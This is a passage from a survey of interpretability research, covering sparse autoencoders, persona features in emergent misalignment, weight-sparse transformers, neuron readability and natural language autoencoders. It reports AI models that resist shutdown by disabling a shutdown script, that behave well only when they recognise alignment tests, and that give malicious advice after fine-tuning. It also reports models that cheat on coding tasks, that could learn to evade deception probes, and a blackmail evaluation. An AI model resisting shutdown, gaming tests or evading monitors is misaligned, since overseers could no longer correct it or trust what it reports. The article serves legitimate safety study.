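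### No fixed list of units

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that models have an ideal, complete set of features. If they do, a large enough dictionary should contain all of these basic units, and separate attempts to find them should roughly agree.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found evidence that sparse autoencoders do not learn a single, complete set of basic features. They moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, a technique they called stitching, and found that smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many of those directions were combinations of simpler parts, which often matched features from a smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary therefore joins some basic features into compounds as well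 as dividing broad features into more basic ones.

The sparsity penalty makes such compound features more likely. If "red" and "square" often occur together, a dictionary with spare features can represent a red square with one active feature instead of two, even if the model stores colour and shape separately. Olah's toy transcoder memorised a repeated list for the same reason.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. It was worse for TopK than for the older ReLU design, although Gao and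 colleagues had found TopK best at reconstruction.

The other 70% of features may still be meaningful. If every run drew its features at random from a fixed pool of real ones, an overlap of 30% would imply a pool of about 440,000, and each dictionary would simply be incomplete. Even then, nobody could tell from a single dictionary which features were missing. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is best seen as a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

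Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can create artificial data with known features, as in the toy models of 2022. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested four modern kinds of SAE on such data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than artificial ones, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features behind them.

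Interpretability scores turned out to be unreliable evidence too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and found that the features received automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This is probably because even an untrained transformer produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can still find features that follow simple patterns in the text. The usual automated scores do not capture the difference that Bricken and colleagues had noticed between their trained model and a version with shuffled weights. Such scores therefore cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned, and researchers need interventions to show this.

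The safety plan in the toy-models paper depended on a complete list of features, so these findings weaken it more than the probing results do. In 2024 the main obstacle seemed to be the compute needed to train a large enough dictionary. The 2025 results suggest that no dictionary of the same kind would provide that list, however large.

### Concepts nobody had named in advance

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the negative results came from tasks in which researchers want to detect or act on a concept they already know. For such tasks, researchers can collect examples and train a probe. Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are more promising when researchers are trying to discover the concept, for example when an auditor wants to know what makes a model biased or a medical researcher wants to know what predicts an illness.

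This distinction explains the pattern of successes and failures well, but SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. They then found that an ordinary linear probe could have shown them the same thing, if they had checked which tokens in a large body of text activated it most. They thought SAEs might still have an advantage because they can separate several independent properties, whereas a probe finds only one direction.

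The most important example of discovery came from OpenAI in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o further on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

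To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased.
2. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see which made it misbehave.
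3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting them made the misbehaving models behave better.
4. They looked at texts that activated these ten features to learn what each one represents.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. These findings suggest why training GPT-4o on bad advice also led it to give malicious answers to other questions. The model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and playing a malicious one makes bad advice more likely. Training on bad advice therefore strengthens its tendency to play a malicious character, even when the question is about something else.

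The feature also gave early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive by other measures.

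Wang and colleagues said that SAEs had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, and that the work made them more optimistic about the approach. They also described it as a relatively easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it reliably and were comparing two very similar models. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading that list might have noticed them, but identifying which features cause misbehaviour still required a test for the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to repair the model without using features.

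Later work on other models supports the explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after similar training. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

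The persona study meets the standard for a qualitative advance better than most work with SAEs. A probe for toxic characters would have been easy to train, but only someone who already suspected that a character linked bad car advice to bank robbery would have thought to train one. The study also shows that features can be useful without being the model's basic units. The toxic persona may well be a compound of simpler features, but that would not make the steering experiments less informative.

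### What Google DeepMind gave up

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now aimed to make as much progress as possible on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas), whether or not the work counted as mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic later changed its priorities too.

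Each project now needs a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help with safety, and a "proxy task", a way to measure progress toward that goal on current models. For example, the goal might be to detect hidden aims in future AI systems, and the proxy task might be to train a model with a secret aim and see whether researchers who haven't been told the aim can find it. The team still does exploratory work, but tries to check after about two weeks whether the findings lead to a testable prediction. It tries simple methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning or changing the prompt, and uses more complicated ones only if those fail.

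The team thought its SAE research showed why this was necessary. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, without knowing what error would be low enough or what a small improvement was worth. It learned far more from trying to apply SAEs to specific tasks. The team also had broader reasons for giving up on complete understanding. Reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away, and models often compensate when researchers remove a component, as GPT-2 small did with its name movers. Newer models also reason at length and use software tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace. The team's urgency came partly from its view that AGI might be only two to five years away.

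The essay's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing being tested from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They found the best direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. Neel Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team, also used this case to argue for simple methods in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

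The result was useful despite resting on very partial understanding, but that also made it risky to interpret. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad actions instead of revealing them. The DeepMind team thought this unlikely but important to check. Checking it requires some understanding of what the direction represents.

The team investigated another case without needing to look inside the model. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. In later tests by another group, some OpenAI coding models resisted shutdown even with this clarification, so confusion may not explain the behaviour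 in all models.

Some readers objected to the whole approach. One argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the greatest scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The team answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up. It agreed that some researchers should continue with basic science, and said only that the next researcher to choose a direction would probably do more good with a practical one.

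### Leo Gao's case for the ambitious aim

Four days later, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He gave two reasons to keep trying to understand networks fully.

Gao argued that understanding a model's mechanisms can make it much easier to work out what is going on, especially when it is hard to choose between explanations from behaviour alone, such as when researchers suspect that a model is secretly working against its developers. Gao compared this to finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess from them what is happening, but a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, often reveals many wrong assumptions at once.

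His other reason is that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and researchers have a better chance of predicting when it will fail if they know why it works. The DeepMind team recognised that its proxy tasks have this weakness, because success on a current model may not carry over to later ones.

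Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious research lacks good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its description, or remove everything outside a circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scored "precisely zero" by the strictest measures he knew, which left plenty of room for improvement but also showed how far away full understanding was. Researchers cannot yet use those measures to tell which method is best, and Gao accepted that they have to use weaker ones for now.

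In the most serious objection, a commenter questioned what full understanding could mean. Models contain so much detail about the world that no person could hold a complete explanation in mind. A researcher could instead try to answer one question at a time, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. If they settle for a fairly reliable answer, the commenter argued, their aim is no longer very different from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended Gao's position on different grounds, arguing that developers who train models to score well on a simple internal signal, such as a probe for deception, encourage them to hide what the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause.

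Gao conceded that full understanding might be impossible. He proposed working towards it by starting with small models, first building a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and then using the lessons to attempt the same for GPT-2. His main evidence that this could work came from OpenAI's latest research, which trained new models with far fewer connections instead of trying to untangle an existing one.

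## November 2025 to November 2026: sparse weights, and the claim that neurons are readable

The research that Gao relied on had appeared in November 2025. In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, so each neuron in a large model has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most of these connections have zero weight. The constraint discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons. This was a new attempt to train models without superposition, the first of the three approaches that Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022.

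### Training with most weights at zero

The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, it kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

To test whether this made circuits simpler, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close quoted text with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well, with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

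The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes, the model did badly on the task.

They then worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to describe completely:

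1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to the residual stream. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Where the text has to close, a head in a later layer forms a query that is always positive. Its keys come from the first neuron's signal, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current token. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

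This account explains why the head attends where it does, which the original attribution graphs did not. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of these nodes have other roles elsewhere in the training text, so the description is complete only for this task.

Another circuit led to a surprising prediction about long lists. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause it to put two closing brackets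 on a flat list. Tests on short lists alone would have given no reason to expect these errors.

### The cost, and a doubt about pruning

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. But the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this problem as unsolved.

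The researchers suggested building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that the same kinds of circuit appear in ordinary models. To connect the two kinds of model directly, they also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They described these results as preliminary.

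The pruning method may also be misleading. Drori (2026, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*) reproduced the main results but gave evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the computation the full model performs. Pruning looks for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, so it can find one that the full model does not rely on in the same way. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The bracket prediction is less open to this doubt because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the unpruned model.

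### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single nonzero MLP weights without choosing a task. They asked when each weight matters, across all the kinds of text the model was trained on.

The researchers set each weight to zero individually and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and proposed about 100 simple rules, written as short programs, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight on only where the rule applied and measured what percentage of the loss from removing the weight was recovered, using the same formula as for feature dictionaries. They then switched the weight on only where the rule did not apply. A good rule recovers at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the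 second, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, switching it on only where the token was *import* or *from* recovered 100%, and switching it on only for other tokens recovered 0%.

The table shows how many sampled weights had a rule that also worked on new text. The stricter test required a weight to pass reliably on average over ten more text samples.

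| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, same stories and architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they differ only in sparsity. Comparing them suggests that sparse training makes individual weights about six times as likely to have a simple explanation by the stricter test, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still failed that test. Most of the rules concern one token or its neighbours, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote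 the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules describe when a weight matters but, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note, not what it computes.

### Splitting an ordinary model's weights into parts

One way to explain an existing model without retraining it is to break up its weights. Lucius Bushnaq had criticised feature dictionaries for their poor reconstructions. In May 2026 he and a team at Goodfire broke up the weights of a small language model, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*).

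VPD approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. When W acts on a list of activations x, the result is approximately

Wx ≈ Σ_c U_c (V_c · x).

Each subcomponent measures how strongly x points along one direction, V_c, and writes that amount along another, U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent computations on features in superposition. An extra term contains the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

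Many different sums give the same matrix, so training has to pick a useful one. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that few subcomponents count as important on any token. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is wholly or partly removed.

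The requirement covers any combination because errors can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, and a weaker test would wrongly classify both as unimportant. Removing only one shows that they matter. With 1,000 unimportant subcomponents there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try. The previous version of the method tried random ones, while VPD searches for those that do the most damage. *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that this search seemed important for finding which parts of a circuit really matter, and that it cast some doubt on circuits found by other methods. Drori's pruning results suggest the same.

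The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, just over half the size of GPT-2 small. VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders under standard training, and it split features less. The subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features. VPD also worked on attention layers, where it found computations spread across several heads. As a demonstration, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit worked as expected.

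Transcoders cannot support this kind of edit directly, because they replace the model's weights with a different function. However, researchers have applied transcoders to commercial models, and results from a 67-million-parameter model are weak evidence about whether VPD will work at that scale.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, questioned whether circuit tracing needed a new set of units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly.

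Those comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its output weights, so every entry mixes contributions from all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect. It freezes the non-linear parts of the model on each prompt, as attribution graphs do, and needs one backward pass rather than the older method's ten.

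They tested this on grammar in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For example, given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results. The model still chose the right verb form when all other neurons were held at their average values, and its preference almost disappeared without those 200. Sparse autoencoder features gave circuits of similar size. The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment and found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

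Neurons need no extra training, and a circuit made of them has no error terms like those that hid parts of Claude's attribution graphs. But the neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily easy to understand. A neuron that helps choose between "does" and "do" may have many unrelated functions in other texts, and this test would not reveal them.

### Cammarata's case against the classic examples

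Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. In October 2026 he argued that this had been a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents his working hypothesis that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers can study neurons directly.

His first piece of evidence is a new version of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and his colleagues had found the early circuits. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret only because there were too few of them, these changes should not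 have helped so much.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated things when they are short of neurons. It is less clearly evidence against the 2022 toy model, which also merged features that always occurred together when space was most limited. And a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories may need fewer features than a language model.

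The car circuit was the only example of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other in print. The circuit seemed to show a network spreading a car signal over several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now points out that no later neuron reads that combination. He thinks the dog neurons respond to cars because of ordinary generalisation and store nothing for later use. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network was misread, though this does not rule out superposition elsewhere.

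### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining cases result from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron can pick up new meanings related to its existing ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

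This kind of explanation is risky because a person can link almost any two concepts through a chain of associations. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings one after another is much better evidence than inventing a link afterwards. Cammarata says he has now watched this happen in many neurons, including the least readable ones he could find in InceptionV1's original architecture.

His estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They count neuron poles, because a neuron in such a model can be strongly active in either direction. Its activation is roughly

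SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where g and u are two lists of learned weights. The first factor acts as a gate that is near zero or positive most of the time, and the second can have either sign. The neuron therefore adds its output direction to the stream on some tokens and subtracts it on others, and these two poles can have different meanings. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%.

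In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure is not directly comparable with the 90%, since the models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation differ. Cammarata himself warns against relying heavily on the 90%, because it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines.

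### Three tests on Qwen3.6

In November, Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of the model, a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and one shared expert processes every token.

The first test measured how many neurons matter at once. On every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 nats, the correct token would typically get about 6% less probability. This increase is small given how many activations were removed, so a short list of strong activations accounts for most of what these neurons contribute to ordinary prediction.

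Next, they took cases where each neuron was strongly active, traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. Grouping by role can differ from grouping by topic, because texts on unrelated subjects may call for the same computation.

In the third set of tests, AI research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated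 neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

The 95% figure is the weakest of these results. Random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject, so a description that is much too broad can still score well, as with earlier automated explanations of features. The 73% figure is more convincing because the predicted values had to work inside the model, but it applies only where activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations usually have a few functions, which a short description can capture.

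### Larger models need more neurons

The paper's sparsity figures came from a single model. The research group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

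| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Gemma figures are mildly encouraging for tractability, since a model with 100 times as many parameters needed only about 20 times as many neurons. But nobody can read an account of one token that involves 286,000 neurons, even if each has a clear label. Circuits for single behaviours can be much smaller. Transluce's 200 neurons only had to preserve a choice between two verb forms, whereas the circuits in this test had to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of text.

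The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2% does not count the neurons in the shared expert, none of which Tigges and colleagues removed. With those included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than Goodfire reported.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because the router sends each expert's neurons only some of the tokens to process. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

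None of these figures directly measures whether each neuron has one meaning, because a network could use hundreds of thousands of neurons at once even if each had only one. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### Which texts the tests used

Another objection is that a neuron can look simple on ordinary text and behave differently on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the prompts and documents it used. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that make models malfunction, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes comparing explanations with what a person could predict just by reading the prompt.

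This is a request for more tests, with no evidence that neurons would fail them. Such tests still matter for safety, because people worry most about what models do in unfamiliar situations. Circuit tracing had failed on one such prompt, the scrambled request for malware, and descriptions of neurons may also be wrong on text unlike what the agents examined.

### Judging neurons by what they write

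Some apparent polysemanticity disappears when researchers look at a neuron's output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

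A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, so changing one neuron rarely made the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

This suggests how a model can store more facts than it has neurons without mixing unrelated concepts. A neuron that promotes "John" can help with any fact whose answer is John, as long as other neurons help determine when it should be active. It also means two teams can agree about what the neurons do but disagree about how many are polysemantic, if one team classifies them by input and the other by output.

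### What the evidence says about the toy model

The 2022 paper on superposition included two kinds of network. The first stored features in a compressed list with no non-linear function. That list resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons, so evidence that neurons are readable cannot refute the main result from this network. Cammarata's claims conflict mainly with the results from the second, the absolute-value network, and with the suggestion that neurons in real models are as polysemantic as that network's were.

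In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors, one of the researchers behind VPD, makes a similar division. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that the stream has a much greater need for compression, which makes sense because the neurons of every layer share its entries. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points out that VPD found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. One would expect it to find more if the neurons were computing many more things than there are neurons.

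Of these reasons, only the VPD count comes from measuring a real language model, and that model is small. Training that favours few subcomponents could also miss rare ones, as feature dictionaries missed rarely mentioned London boroughs. Work on toy networks somewhat supports the argument about interference. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. Superposition in neurons therefore seems harder to learn than the absolute-value network suggested, though later work found that it can arise under a different loss.

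Goodfire's tests also reveal little about weak activations, where many neurons in the absolute-value network mixed in other features. Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations, and justify this by showing that removing the weak ones has little effect on the average loss. But a rare feature can matter a great deal when it occurs and still have little effect on the average loss. Their results are good evidence that most of what neurons do in ordinary prediction is readable, but much weaker evidence that weak activations contain no other features.

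Even if neurons were readable, the weights between them would still be hard to read, as the fixed weights between transcoder features were. Units that share the residual stream can have large weights between them even when they are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these interference weights and study them in a one-layer transformer. They still treat neurons as polysemantic, but their argument about the residual stream does not depend on this, and they point out that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features. To read a model's general rules from its weights, as they could for a single pair of quotation marks, researchers would need to tell which connections the model uses and which are interference.

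## December 2025 to December 2026: describing internal states in words

Researchers sometimes need to know what a model's activations represent, but not how its weights produced them, for example when checking whether the model has recognised a safety test as it answers. Probes can help, but each new property needs its own labelled examples. From December 2025, researchers published several methods that describe activations in ordinary words.

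### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt where tokens would normally go, add a question in English, and train the oracle on cases where they know the answer. Earlier work had trained such models on a narrow range of questions. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues added classification tasks and the task of predicting the text around the token the activations came from, which needs no labels. The added variety consistently improved the results.

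They then tested the oracles on models that had received further training, for instance on biographical facts or harmful behaviour. The oracles recovered some of this information even when it was not in the prompt, although they had not been trained on activations from such models. The best oracles matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals on all four main tasks, and matched or beat every other method tested on three of them.

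An oracle's answers are hard to check because it is a capable language model and can guess plausible ones. Training it also requires known answers, which researchers can supply for facts about a text but not for conclusions that a model reached and never wrote down.

### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May. An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the activation has to pass through a piece of text instead of a short list of features. It uses three copies of the same language model:

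1. The target model, which training leaves unchanged, reads some text. The researchers record its residual stream h at one token.
2. The activation verbalizer receives h and writes a description of it, called an explanation.
3. The activation reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ similar to h. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives a version of the objective in which the score is their cosine similarity. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes explanations, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

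This objective rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. They start as copies of a model that writes ordinary English, which probably helps keep the explanations readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. For example, the explanations mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the target model could have inferred it from the conversation.

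The reconstruction score also needs a baseline, since activations from unrelated texts can resemble each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. In a hypothetical example, if mismatched pairs averaged 0.6, a score of 0.8 would be only halfway from the baseline to a perfect match. Even a score well above the baseline applies to the explanation as a whole and doesn't show which of its claims are right.

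### What the explanations revealed about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. One check gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In some runs Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA explanations of its activations described the situation as a constructed scenario.

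Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations also showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations.

The verbalizer probably doesn't mention tests at random, since it rarely mentions them for real conversations. But because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude, it might infer from other information in the activation that the text looks like a test, even if the target model had not. Anthropic's researchers therefore try to confirm such findings with other methods.

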